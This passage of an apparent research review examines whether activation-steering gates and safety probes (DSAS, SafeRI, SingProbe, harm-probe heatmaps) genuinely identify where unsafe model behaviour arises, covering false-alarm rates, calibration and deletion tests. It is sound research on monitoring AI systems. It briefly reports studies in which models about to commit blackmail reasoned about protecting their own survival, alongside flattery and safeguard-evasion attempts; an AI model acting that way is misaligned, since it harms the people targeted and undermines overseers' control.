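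Gates trained this way can steer much better than gates trained to detect. Over eleven tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 86.5 on average, compared with 65.1 for steering at a fixed strength and 67.7 for DSAS, whose gate is a trained detector. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to DSAS's training objective and partly to its use of one overall strength for every layer.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to nine models, nine languages and fourteen behavioral directions, such as formal or humorous writing. The learned gates outperformed fixed-strength steering in every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points out of 100. Heatmaps of the gate values show strong activity at particular tokens and layers. The paper calls this "a form of built-in interpretability" and says in a footnote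 that the gates are useful for "auditing how a direction is used at inference".

On claim 1 the footnote is right, since each value is exactly the amount of d that the method added at that point. But the training objective makes it hard to infer from the values which tokens needed steering:

loss = prediction loss + λ · average of (α − α*)²

Here α is the gate value w·h + b, and α* is the fixed strength that worked best for that family of models. Gurgurov and colleagues added the penalty because the gates could otherwise shrink toward zero or stop firing. Without it, the average score fell by 4.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

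The penalty pulls every gate value toward α*, whether or not the token needs a push. At a token where steering makes no difference to the reply, the penalty is the only influence left, and it favors normal strength. Where no steering would be best, the result is a compromise. Suppose the prediction loss at some token grows as α², so that 0 is ideal, while α* is 0.5, as for the Llama models, and λ is 1. The sum α² + (α − 0.5)² is smallest at α = 0.25, so the heatmap would show half the normal strength at a token that needs none. (In practice, one w and one b serve all the tokens at a layer, so training can't set each value separately.)

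Readers of these heatmaps should therefore compare the values with α*, not zero. They also need to know λ, which the researchers chose by validation from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Depending on λ, the same color could reflect the text in one heatmap and mostly the penalty in another.

Gurgurov and colleagues dropped the penalty when training gates for two or three attributes at once, but the gate values then depended on which other attributes were being steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, separately trained gates had the same sign at 71 percent of the layer and token positions, while jointly trained gates using the same directions did so at only 39 percent. So a gate value for "formal" can change because another gate is steering toward German, even if the need for formality is the same.

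As a randomization check, Hsu and colleagues also replaced the direction d with random vectors and retrained the gates. In Qwen2.5-7B, random directions with trained gates scored 72.4 on average, compared with 32.0 for a random direction at fixed strength and 65.1 for the real direction at fixed strength. The real direction with a trained gate remained clearly better, and in the other three models random directions with trained gates scored below real directions at fixed strength. Still, much of the success of these gates doesn't depend on d representing the concept. A gate trained on a random vector would also produce a heatmap, but its values couldn't show where the concept was needed because the vector doesn't represent any concept.

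### Good places to push

CFP's advantage over the coin flip is evidence that, with the limits on the projection included, steering changes the outcome more at the tokens CFP selects than at random ones. It does not establish that these tokens cause the toxicity in the toxicity task, which is claim 4.

CFP's advantage over the coin flip in the toxicity task can't establish that the tokens it selects were the source of the toxicity. CFP beats the coin flip by a similar factor in the emotion experiments, where the model continues neutral text and CFP selects the tokens least aligned with fear. Those tokens aren't causing unwanted behavior, because there is none. In the toxicity task, an insult may result from the wording of the prompt even if the most effective place to prevent it is just before the insult. Testing claim 4 would require a deletion test on the prompt with the gate off.

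A score can also predict what a model will do without helping to choose where to steer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened Qwen3-1.7B's written reasoning on math problems by steering at paragraph breaks toward continuing the solution instead of checking it again. Some checks correct mistakes, so a good gate would not steer at those. A probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. But neither of the two selective versions of the method tested improved the trade-off between accuracy and length.

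Claim 1 also becomes harder to support when a gate has a budget, memory or randomness. The budget determines CFP's threshold, so a token with the same activations can go unsteered at p = 0.1 and be steered at p = 0.5. With CLABS, the current activations don't determine whether a token is steered, even when the budget is fixed. In the run above, token 5 has the same alignment as token 1 but a higher probability of steering because of the tokens before it, and the random draw would still leave it unsteered about half the time. To explain why CLABS steered a particular token, an engineer would need a record of the current error, the running average, p₀ and the random draw.

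## A safety adapter switched on by a running risk score

A gate can also switch on extra weights that make the model behave more safely, instead of adding a steering vector. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, built such a gate for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The models already refused most harmful requests, and the gate was meant to correct the remaining failures without disturbing safe replies. A small classifier, the recognizer, scores the reply at every step and turns on the extra weights when the reply seems to be heading for unsafe content. According to the paper, the recognizer predicts whether the next token is "likely to move the trajectory into an unsafe region". This is claim 3, which the published tests address only in part.

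### How the adapter turns on and off

The extra weights form a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a cheap and common way to retrain a model. For a weight matrix W, training produces two much narrower matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses

W + 2·g·BA

where g is 1 when the adapter is on and 0 when it is off. In Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the experiments, the adapter has about 6 million weights, spread over the middle five layers. The recognizer has only 8,194. It is a linear classifier that reads the last layer's activations at the latest token and returns r, the probability that the reply is about to become unsafe.

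The score takes effect one step late. At each step, a single pass over the text so far produces both the probabilities for the next token and the activations that the recognizer reads, so the probabilities are already fixed when r becomes available. If r exceeds 0.8 at step 20, the adapter first influences token 21.

A crossing turns the adapter on for eight steps, and any further crossing restarts the count:

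c_{t+1} = 8 if r_t > 0.8, otherwise max(c_t − 1, 0)

The adapter is on whenever the counter c is above 0. A crossing at step 20 turns it on for tokens 21 to 28, and another at step 25 extends this to token 33. To explain why the adapter was on at token 28 (claim 1), an engineer has to look at the previous eight scores, because the score at step 28 doesn't affect it. A picture colored by score would therefore need separate marks to show where the adapter was on.

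### One labeled position per response

Ma and colleagues made their training data from SPA-VL, a public collection of questions about images with preferred and rejected responses. A multi-agent procedure selected responses that turn unsafe and located the point just before the first clearly risky token. The activations at that point were the only positive example from each response. The negative examples came from the prompt and the early part of the answer, and they excluded every other position from training. They trained the adapter separately to continue from the same point with a transition such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe answer.

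These labels are much more specific than DSAS's sentence averages, but they don't constrain most of the scores shown in a colored picture. The researchers discarded the risky text after the labeled point, so training doesn't determine the scores there. The coloring could darken just before a set of dangerous instructions and fade while the model writes them, and the recognizer would still fit its training data perfectly.

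Ma and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content may emerge gradually and that its starting point isn't always a single token. Labeling the start too early causes needless intervention, and labeling it too late lets unsafe text through. The one-step delay makes this problem more pressing because, by the paper's equations, the pass that produces the labeled activations also produces the probabilities for the first risky token. If the recognizer fires exactly where it was trained to, the adapter switches on too late to affect that token.

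### Safety gains and their cost

The researchers compared each original model with a gated version and with a version that kept the same adapter on all the time. The safety score averages five benchmarks, and the general score averages three tests of image understanding. Higher is better for both scores.

| Model | Safety, base | Safety, gated | Safety, always on | General, base | General, gated | General, always on |
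|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.56 | 88.88 | 89.41 | 67.85 | 67.64 | 60.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.57 | 88.28 | 87.83 | 66.32 | 64.85 | 57.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.54 | 87.70 | 84.68 | 61.05 | 62.21 | 44.82 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 83.49 | 84.27 | 85.64 | 59.45 | 58.93 | 54.84 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, the gated adapter gave most of the safety gain of the always-on adapter and avoided nearly all of its loss in general ability. It lowered general ability by 0.21, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.59 between training runs.

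The gate prevented a loss on XSTest but limited the adapter's benefit on MSSBench. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The always-on adapter lowered the score from 90.50 to 81.33, presumably because the model refused too many harmless requests, while the gated version stayed at 90.50. In MSSBench, the image determines whether a request is dangerous, and a model that helped every time would score 50. The always-on adapter raised the score from 52.33 to 66.12, but the gated version reached only 56.92, about a third of that improvement.

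As with DSAS, a good trade-off doesn't show that the gate picks the right tokens. The results for different window lengths are also hard to reconcile with accurate timing. Safety was 88.84 with a window of four steps and 88.88 with eight, but 86.54 with twelve, no better than without the adapter. A longer window should bring safety closer to that of the always-on adapter, which was the safest version of this model.

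The threshold also mattered a lot. At 0.7, the average over five benchmarks was 0.45 points below the original model's, and at 0.8 it was 1.46 points above. Ma and colleagues chose both settings using benchmarks that also appear in their main results, which probably inflates the gated version's scores somewhat.

### Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt

A detector that seems to monitor the answer may actually be reacting to the request. To check this, Ma and colleagues built counterfactual pairs from XSTest prompts, each with two openings of an answer to the same prompt. The safe opening refuses or redirects, and the unsafe one shows willingness to comply. The recognizer flags an opening if any of its tokens scores above 0.8. In Qwen3.5-9B, it flagged 92.0 percent of the unsafe openings (recall), and 88.5 percent of the openings it flagged were unsafe (precision).

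This means the answer must contribute to SafeRI's score, though the prompt may contribute too. A detector that scored the prompt alone would give both openings in a pair the same score, so it would flag both or neither, and its precision would be exactly 50 percent at any threshold. *CLEAR* (2026) does use a prompt-only score, which it computes before the reply begins and uses to set the strength of a safety adapter.

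In each pair, one opening sounds like a refusal and the other sounds willing, so a detector of phrases such as "I can't help with that" could do well without any information about what the model will write next. Separating an opening's wording from what follows would take examples where the two don't match, such as a disclaimer followed by dangerous instructions, or a cheerful "Sure" followed by harmless advice.

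The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark of 210 manually checked responses that includes some examples of this kind. Some responses become unsafe after a disclaimer or background information, while others begin with a similarly safe passage and remain safe. When attached to the model Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe ranked unsafe tokens above safe ones on this benchmark with an AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence that a probe can react to more than refusal wording, but SingProbe is a different probe, and it was tested on detecting whether text has already become unsafe.

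The meaning of "unsafe" is also unclear in some of SafeRI's pairs. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and the paper doesn't specify which of them the pairs use. For a harmless prompt, such as one asking how to kill a frozen computer program, a willing answer is the right one. Any pairs built on such prompts would test whether the model is willing to answer rather than whether its answer is dangerous.

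The openings may also differ from what the model would write itself. *Thought Branches* compared two ways of inserting sentences into a model's reasoning to discourage blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had effects near zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in that context had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. A recognizer's scores on constructed openings may likewise be a poor guide to its scores on the model's own replies.

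### Most alarms are false when unsafe answers are rare

The test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, but a deployed model that refuses most harmful requests produces far fewer unsafe openings than safe ones. According to the published figures, the recognizer flags 92 percent of unsafe openings, and 88.5 percent of the openings it flags are unsafe. With 100 openings of each kind, it would therefore flag 92/0.885 ≈ 104 in total, including about 12 safe ones. The table applies these rates of 92 percent for unsafe openings and 12 percent for safe ones to 10,000 openings.

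| Share of openings that are unsafe | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,600 | 598 | 88% |
| 10% | 920 | 1,076 | 46% |
| 1% | 92 | 1,183 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,194 | 0.8% |

At 1 percent, someone who took each dark patch as a sign of an unsafe answer would be wrong 93 times in 100, so the patches are of little use as an explanation. The gate might still be worth using, because a false alarm only turns on the adapter for a few tokens.

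The calculation assumes that safe openings in deployment resemble the refusals in the test. Most conversations have nothing to do with danger and should cause fewer false alarms. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the safety probe on Ling-3.0-flash flagged 0.01 percent of replies to ordinary questions about topics like mathematics and programming. At that rate, with the same recall and 1 percent of openings unsafe, about 99 percent of alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms therefore depends mostly on how often the probe flags safe replies to risky-sounding prompts and how common those prompts are.

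SingProbe's results also show how F1 can fall when unsafe answers are rare. On prepared responses to XSTest prompts, its F1 was 0.89. When the model wrote its own replies, F1 fell to 0.54, even though 99 percent of the probe's decisions agreed with the majority vote of three other detectors. The developers attribute such low scores largely to the small number of unsafe replies.

### Activation "causes" that describe the surrounding text

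Ma and colleagues also sorted the gate's first activation in each reply into four categories, which they call causes:

- Input-induced: the user's request clearly shows harmful intent or an attempt to get around safeguards.
- Unsafe drift: the text just before the activation has started to become unsafe.
- Self-drift: the request isn't clearly unsafe, but the model introduces harmful content on its own.
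- False activation: the text around the activation is harmless.

Most activations were input-induced, and between 3.87 and 7.95 percent were false, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers warn that the first result reflects benchmarks full of harmful requests and doesn't show that the detector relies only on the prompt. It also isn't evidence that the prompt caused any particular activation, because each category only describes the text near the activation, and nobody changed that text to see whether the score would change.

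When a harmful request precedes a drifting answer, the request, the answer or both could have raised the score. A deletion test would compute the score twice more, once with only the request replaced by a harmless one and once with only the answer replaced. If only replacing the answer brought the score below 0.8, the answer would be the better explanation for the alarm, regardless of the category assigned to the activation.

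The percentage of false activations is a share of activations, so it can't be compared with the 12 percent of safe openings that the recognizer flagged. The definitions may also hide many unnecessary activations. If the gate opens just before the model would have refused a harmful request, the activation fits the input-induced category, even though the adapter wasn't needed.

There may be many such cases, because the original Qwen3.5-9B already answered 95.47 percent of SPA-VL's harmful test requests safely. The paper doesn't report how often the gate opened. If it opened on 200 of 1,000 such requests, at most about 45 of the original replies would have been unsafe, so at least about 155 activations would have been unnecessary, and all of them could count as input-induced.

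### Letting the model continue with the adapter off

Continuing each activated reply with the gate off would show which activations were necessary, and SafeRI's experiments already include such a continuation for every activated reply. In the benchmark runs, the models always chose the most probable token, and the gated model is identical to the original until the gate first opens, so both should write the same words up to that point. The original model's reply is therefore what the gated model would have written without the adapter. Ma and colleagues could have counted how many of the replies that triggered the gate were unsafe in the original model, but they report only overall scores and an illustration about nuclear weapons, in which the original model goes on to give manufacturing details and the gated model refuses.

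Deployed models usually sample tokens at random, so a fuller test would need many continuations from each point where the adapter switched on, and from low-scoring positions in other replies to the same prompt. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance of misbehavior, about 80 in 100 continuations would be unsafe. A score could be useful without being a probability, as long as higher scores went with higher rates of unsafe continuations.

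The number of continuations needed depends on the precision required. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimated how often Qwen3-8B's replies became unsafe after their first ten tokens. Estimates from eight continuations typically differed from those based on 128 by 0.10, and estimates from 16 differed by 0.07. Using 16 continuations instead of 128 changed whether about 4 percent of the openings were classed as safe or unsafe.

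The closest published test of claim 3 is again in the *SingProbe Technical Report*. The developers took 500 prompts with safe answer openings, recorded the score at the last token of each opening and generated eight continuations of each. About 2 percent of the continuations were unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43 percent in the highest, compared with 12 percent overall. Because the openings were all safe, the probe couldn't have been reacting to harmful text already in them.

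This is evidence for claim 3, with two qualifications. Most continuations were safe even in the highest-scoring group, so a high score indicated a raised risk of an unsafe continuation but did not reliably predict one. The prompts also differed, so a detector that scored only how dangerous the request was might have produced a similar trend.

A second SingProbe experiment partly addresses the differences between prompts. The developers chose 16 openings for which three to five of eight continuations had been unsafe, generated 24 short extensions of each opening, and then generated eight continuations of each extension. Discarding the higher-scoring half of the extensions lowered the share of unsafe continuations to 53 percent, while discarding a random half left it at about 76 percent. Since all the openings had started with similar risks, the score must have reflected something beyond the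 general danger of a request. The 76 percent is oddly high for openings chosen because about half their continuations were unsafe, so the comparison between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate.

A probe trained to detect unsafe text may be poor at forecasting whether a model's continuation will be unsafe. Huang and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with its average share of unsafe continuations. For ordinary linear probes, the error ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, where 0 is perfect. A detector that also read activations but learned from the sampled rates of unsafe continuations had an error of 0.029. Its individual predictions were typically off by about 0.3, but the calibration error was much smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the group averages.

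Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They generated ten continuations after every sentence of a model's reasoning and answer, for six behaviors that included refusal and flattery. Linear probes trained on how often each behavior occurred in those continuations predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 percent accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behavior had already occurred, did much worse early in the reasoning and caught up toward the end. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent present and future behavior differently. Part of the gap could also arise because reasoning is a different kind of text from final answers, so any probe trained only on answers would do worse on it.

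They also report that a small change in wording can alter the outcome. The model complied with a harmful request in 70 percent of continuations after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to", and in 40 percent after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". But each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could easily be chance.

Other studies suggest that activations carry information about how a reply will end. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that a linear probe could predict from partial reasoning whether the final answer would be safe, and did so better than monitors reading the text. SafeRI's recognizer may also be able to predict risky text to some extent, because its positive examples come from just before such text. But each label records how one response continued, and the same opening might usually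 have led to a safe answer.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, replaced labels of this kind with forecasts. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" isn't yet explicitly harmful, but many of its likely continuations are. The team labeled each opening with the average harmfulness of 16 continuations, four from each of four language models. In a test of streamed text, a detector trained on these labels missed 4.9 percent of unsafe responses, while a similarly sized version of Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9 percent. For claim 3, though, the continuations have to come from the monitored model, because an opening that usually leads one model to give instructions may usually lead another to refuse.

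A score can predict a behavior accurately without identifying its cause. In *Thought Branches*, models that were about to commit blackmail often wrote sentences about protecting their own survival. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until such a sentence and anything similar was gone, the final decision hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A score that rose on the survival sentences might therefore predict blackmail well, even though those sentences did little to cause it.

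### Scores after the adapter has been on

As with DSAS, once the gate opens, the scores are computed from activations that the intervention has changed. A low score is then weak evidence that the original model would now behave safely. Ma and colleagues trained the recognizer only on the original model, so it may also be less reliable on these changed activations. The same scores are used to determine when the adapter turns off.

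The adapter can still affect the scores after it is switched off. The words generated while it was on remain in the text. Most systems also cache the vectors computed for earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, so later tokens would still be computed using vectors that the adapter had changed. SafeRI's equations, read literally, recompute these vectors at every step, which would remove the adapter's direct effect on the activations.

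Steering experiments show that both the text and the cache can affect a model's later behavior. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models toward positive or negative states while the models wrote about one of two invented places, then turned the steering off and asked them to choose between the places. The same text still influenced the choice when it was processed again without steering, and in five of seven models the original cache had a clear further effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered a model only while it built the cache for a first exchange whose text was already fixed, and the steering remained detectable in the model's later answers.

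SafeRI's first activation in a reply avoids these complications because the adapter hasn't yet influenced the text or the cache. For later activations, an experimenter has to choose what to hold fixed when continuing with the gate off. Reprocessing the text without the adapter shows how the original model would continue it, while keeping the cache shows what would have happened if the adapter had stayed off from that point on.

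## Heatmaps of harmful words

Researchers also color text by probe score to find out which words a model treats as harmful. For *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and weapons. Their heatmaps show phrases such as "confidential company databases" in red, but harmless words like "say", "top" and "stopped" also scored above 0.9. These scores don't trigger interventions, so the heatmaps are useful only if they help explain the model's behavior.

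### How harmless words came to score high

Each probe was trained on ten prompts about one kind of harm and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Training used the activations at every token, so the word "the" in a question about weapons apparently counted as an example of weapons. The probes were right 90 percent of the time on held-out data. That data was 10 percent of the total, which is only two prompts, unless it was made up of other tokens from the training prompts. On a new set of 100 harmful requests and 100 school math problems, average accuracy fell to 65 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

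Shah and colleagues then ran 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts through the model and ranked the words by score. They did this for five kinds of harm, using the layers that had done best on the new data. These are three of the resulting lists:

| Probe | Ten highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Employment scams, layer 11 | priority, website, stopped, warned, culprit, chief, say, features, top, high |
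| Weapon, layer 16 | Talal, the, Halifax, security, Fairfield, spokesman, beyond, precise, experience, terrorism |
| Data theft, layer 19 | the, Fairfield, Talal, Halifax, security, beyond, spokesman, precise, experience, hardware |

The lists for weapons and data theft share nine of their ten words, and the two probes' scores for each shared word differ by at most 0.01. The probes' weights help explain this. At all but one layer, a single direction accounts for at least 95 percent of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors, so the probes mostly measure the same thing. The clusters Shah and colleagues found among the vectors matched the dataset's grouping of harms no better than chance. Every probe had to separate its prompts from ordinary instructions, and any general difference between the two datasets, including their phrasing, would have helped all 55. A map labeled "weapon"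 may therefore show little that is specific to weapons.

The word "the" must occur in a large share of the 300 prompts. Its score of 0.94 either comes from a single occurrence, and so reflects the surrounding text, or means that the probe gives high scores to almost everything.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They warn that the scores "are not always aligned with the true notions of harmfulness" and suggest that the probes may have learned patterns of usage from the training data. They recommend inspecting the maps by hand and comparing layers. Inspection can expose an obviously bad map, but it may miss an unfaithful one that looks plausible.

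The heatmaps also make the contrasts look stronger by rescaling the scores for each prompt and layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A harmless sentence with raw scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 would appear as 0, 0.2 and 1, with one word in full red. For the maps that compare prompts with the model's replies, they chose prompts that contained top-ranked words, so some red was almost guaranteed. In the weapon maps, "weapons", "chemical" and "attack" scored consistently high, which is some evidence that the probe responds to talk of weapons. They could have tested whether it responds to weapons in particular by coloring the same text with a probe for an unrelated topic, such as the one for tax planning.

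The paper also tests whether the direction shared by the probes affects behavior. On 100 harmful requests, steering away from this direction raised the share of safe replies from 89 percent to as much as 100 percent, with a small loss of general ability. Removing the direction entirely raised the share only to 91 percent. The requests stayed the same in both experiments, so the results can't show which words led to a harmful reply.

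### A word's score reflects the words before it

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so part of a text's meaning can end up on tokens that mean almost nothing by themselves. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) showed this with movie reviews in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by removing the directions that carried positive or negative sentiment. Removing them at every token cut the model's accuracy by 38 percent, and removing them only at commas cut it by 18 percent, nearly half as much. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71 percent when they were removed at every token and by 18 percent when they were removed only at commas, about a quarter as much.

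A sentiment heatmap could thus show a dark comma in "a gorgeous, witty movie". The activations at that comma help the model reach its answer, but the comma isn't the reason the review counts as positive. Deleting it from the text would probably change little, since "gorgeous" would still be there. Words like "say" and "stopped" may likewise have scored high because they came after a phrase that the probe associates with harm.

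Some probes allow an exact division of the score among earlier positions. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to recognize the relation a model is about to complete, such as a bridge that crosses a river. The probe reads the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model writes the second name. Each head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier positions, and a linear probe adds up its inputs, so

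score = constant + sum over positions j of (probe weights · contribution from j)

The term for each position is its TokenScore. The weights here are the weights for the predicted relation minus an average of the weights for the other relations. The probe had 16 relations to choose from and five training examples of each, and it reached F1 scores of 67 to 72 percent in four models.

In one correct prediction, "crosses" and "bridge" both had high TokenScores, although "bridge" often accompanies the relation without stating it. Popovič and Färber therefore checked whether the probe was merely spotting typical words. About half of the positive TokenScore fell on words characteristic of the predicted relation in the training examples. But TokenScore correlated only weakly with how characteristic a word was (a rank correlation of about 0.1), and only 5 to 8 percent of wrong predictions met a strict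 definition of word-spotting.

This division explains the probe better than a map of raw scores would, but it traces the information back only one step. The contribution from "crosses" at a middle layer may already include information that earlier layers moved there from other words. Popovič and Färber also state that TokenScores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation.

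### Deleting words and measuring twice

A deletion test can show which input words raised the detector's score and which changed the model's behavior, if the experimenter measures both after every deletion.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, set out two widely used measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer on text x, and let r be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

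comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top-ranked words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be small, despite what the name suggests. For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent and average the results. They repeat this with random scores as a baseline.

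Their results for movie reviews show why agreement with human readers is a poor substitute for measuring the effect of removing words. Of the three ways of scoring words they compared, the classifier's attention weights agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence. But removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered the probability by only 0.13 on average, compared with 0.06 for random words. Removing the words chosen by LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on many altered copies of the text, lowered it by 0.19.

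With a trigger score, m can be either the detector's score or the rate of the behavior. For example, an invented detector warns when a model is about to agree with a user's mistake. The user writes, "Astronomy question: I'm sure the seasons come from Earth's changing distance from the sun, right?" (The seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis.) The detector's score is 0.90, and the model agrees with the mistake in 60 percent of sampled replies.

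| Text | Detector score | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Without "Astronomy" | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Without "I'm sure" | 0.88 | 0.10 |

"Astronomy" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for the detector but 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 for the model's behavior. "I'm sure" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 for the detector and 0.50 for the behavior.

The sufficiency test needs a small adjustment, because a prompt containing only the word "Astronomy" has no mistake for the model to agree with. The experimenter can always keep the claim about the seasons and remove only one or both of the two expressions, so keeping "Astronomy" means deleting "I'm sure". The sufficiency of "Astronomy" is then 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 for the detector, which is excellent, and 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 for the behavior, which is poor.

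So "Astronomy" explains the detector's score almost completely but explains almost nothing about the model's behavior. This could happen if most of the mistaken users in the detector's training data happened to ask about astronomy. A heatmap of raw scores might not highlight either expression. If the probe's score peaks at the end of the message, the darkest word could be "right".

With 100 replies to each version, the difference between two rates near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.07. A drop of 0.50 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but a drop of 0.02 is indistinguishable from no change.

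### Deletion can produce unnatural text

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training, so a change in its output may be a reaction to broken language. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) recommends training the model on texts with missing words to make it more robust. That works for a classifier built for the purpose, but for a deployed chat model, the results would describe the retrained model instead of the one people use.

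Erasing words can make a text unnatural, and replacing them with fluent text avoids this. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained separate language models to write the replacements. They counted a text as unnatural if the model being explained assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, erasing words from movie reviews made 20 to 81 percent of the reviews unnatural, depending on which method had chosen the words, while replacing the words made 1 to 11 percent unnatural. For a version fine-tuned to classify the reviews, erasing words made hardly any of them unnatural by this measure. Unnatural text is therefore most a concern for general-purpose models, which are also the models that safety gates usually monitor.

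Replacing words also adds new content, however. The editors receive the target answer, so they may insert words strong enough to change the model's answer regardless of how the original words affected it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit the model's shortcuts in this way. On news articles, no explanation method consistently beat choosing words at random for the instruction-tuned model.

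The choice between deleting and replacing words can reverse the result of testing an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 percent of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They then measured how often the kept words preserved the model's answer better than random selections of the same size. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top words by attention in Llama 3.2 3B beat random selections 86 percent of the time with deletion but only 43 percent with replacement. On long movie reviews, the same model's top words did so 71 percent of the time with deletion and 92 percent with replacement. The replacements weren't fluent either (one example reads "gorgeous a seductive an"), so this comparison tests the effect of keeping a text's length more than the effect of keeping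 it natural.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method with deletion. In 18 of them, the explanation beat the random selections less than half the time, although six of these were within three points of 50 percent. Without the random baseline, a drop caused by any damage to the text could have passed for evidence of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two ways of altering the text and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty.

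Comparisons between heatmaps also have to keep the same amount of text for each map. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a softer test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A map whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80 words in 100, and one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30, so the first can do better just by preserving more of the text. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores in each map to a single power, chosen so that every map keeps the same share of words on average. They run the test normally, to see how the model would actually respond, and again with the attention weights frozen at their original values, to isolate the content that each removed word supplied. Without freezing, removing a word also changes how much the model attends to the remaining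 ones.

In the astronomy example, the experimenter could replace "I'm sure" with "I think", "I read that" and "my sister says" in turn. If agreement fell each time, broken language would be an unlikely cause. Measuring both the detector score and the behavior also gives some protection, because the detector and the model receive the same altered text. Strange wording alone can't easily explain why one deletion affects only the detector and another only the behavior.

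### SHAP values for SAE features

An explanation can divide a detector's score among parts of the activations instead of among words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether such a division also predicts what those parts do in the model. The study used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an SAE that represents its layer-7 activations as 32,768 features. A linear probe on these features classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 76 percent accuracy.

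SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a linear probe, this reduces to

SHAP value of feature j = w_j × (x_j − μ_j)

where x_j is the feature's activation in the review and μ_j is its average in 100 background reviews. The values add up exactly to the difference between the probe's score for this review and its average score for the background reviews, so as an explanation of the probe they are exact.

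Xie and Al-Moubayed measured each feature's effect on GPT-2 by increasing that feature alone at the last token and recording how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They deliberately used the model's output rather than the probe's. The table gives rank correlations over the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5 percent of reviews. It also includes a second probe, a small neural network.

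| Attribution | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 differed reliably from zero. SHAP weakly indicated which features mattered, but did not indicate whether they pushed toward "wonderful" or "awful". In smaller random samples of 20 features, no correlation differed reliably from zero after correction.

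Averaging may explain much of the failure on direction. The SHAP values in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews, so for the linear probe each one equals w_j times the difference between the feature's average in those reviews and its average in the 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely random. SHAP values for single reviews don't have this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these values with the effects of removing active features and found that they did better on direction than the averaged values, but the correlations were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

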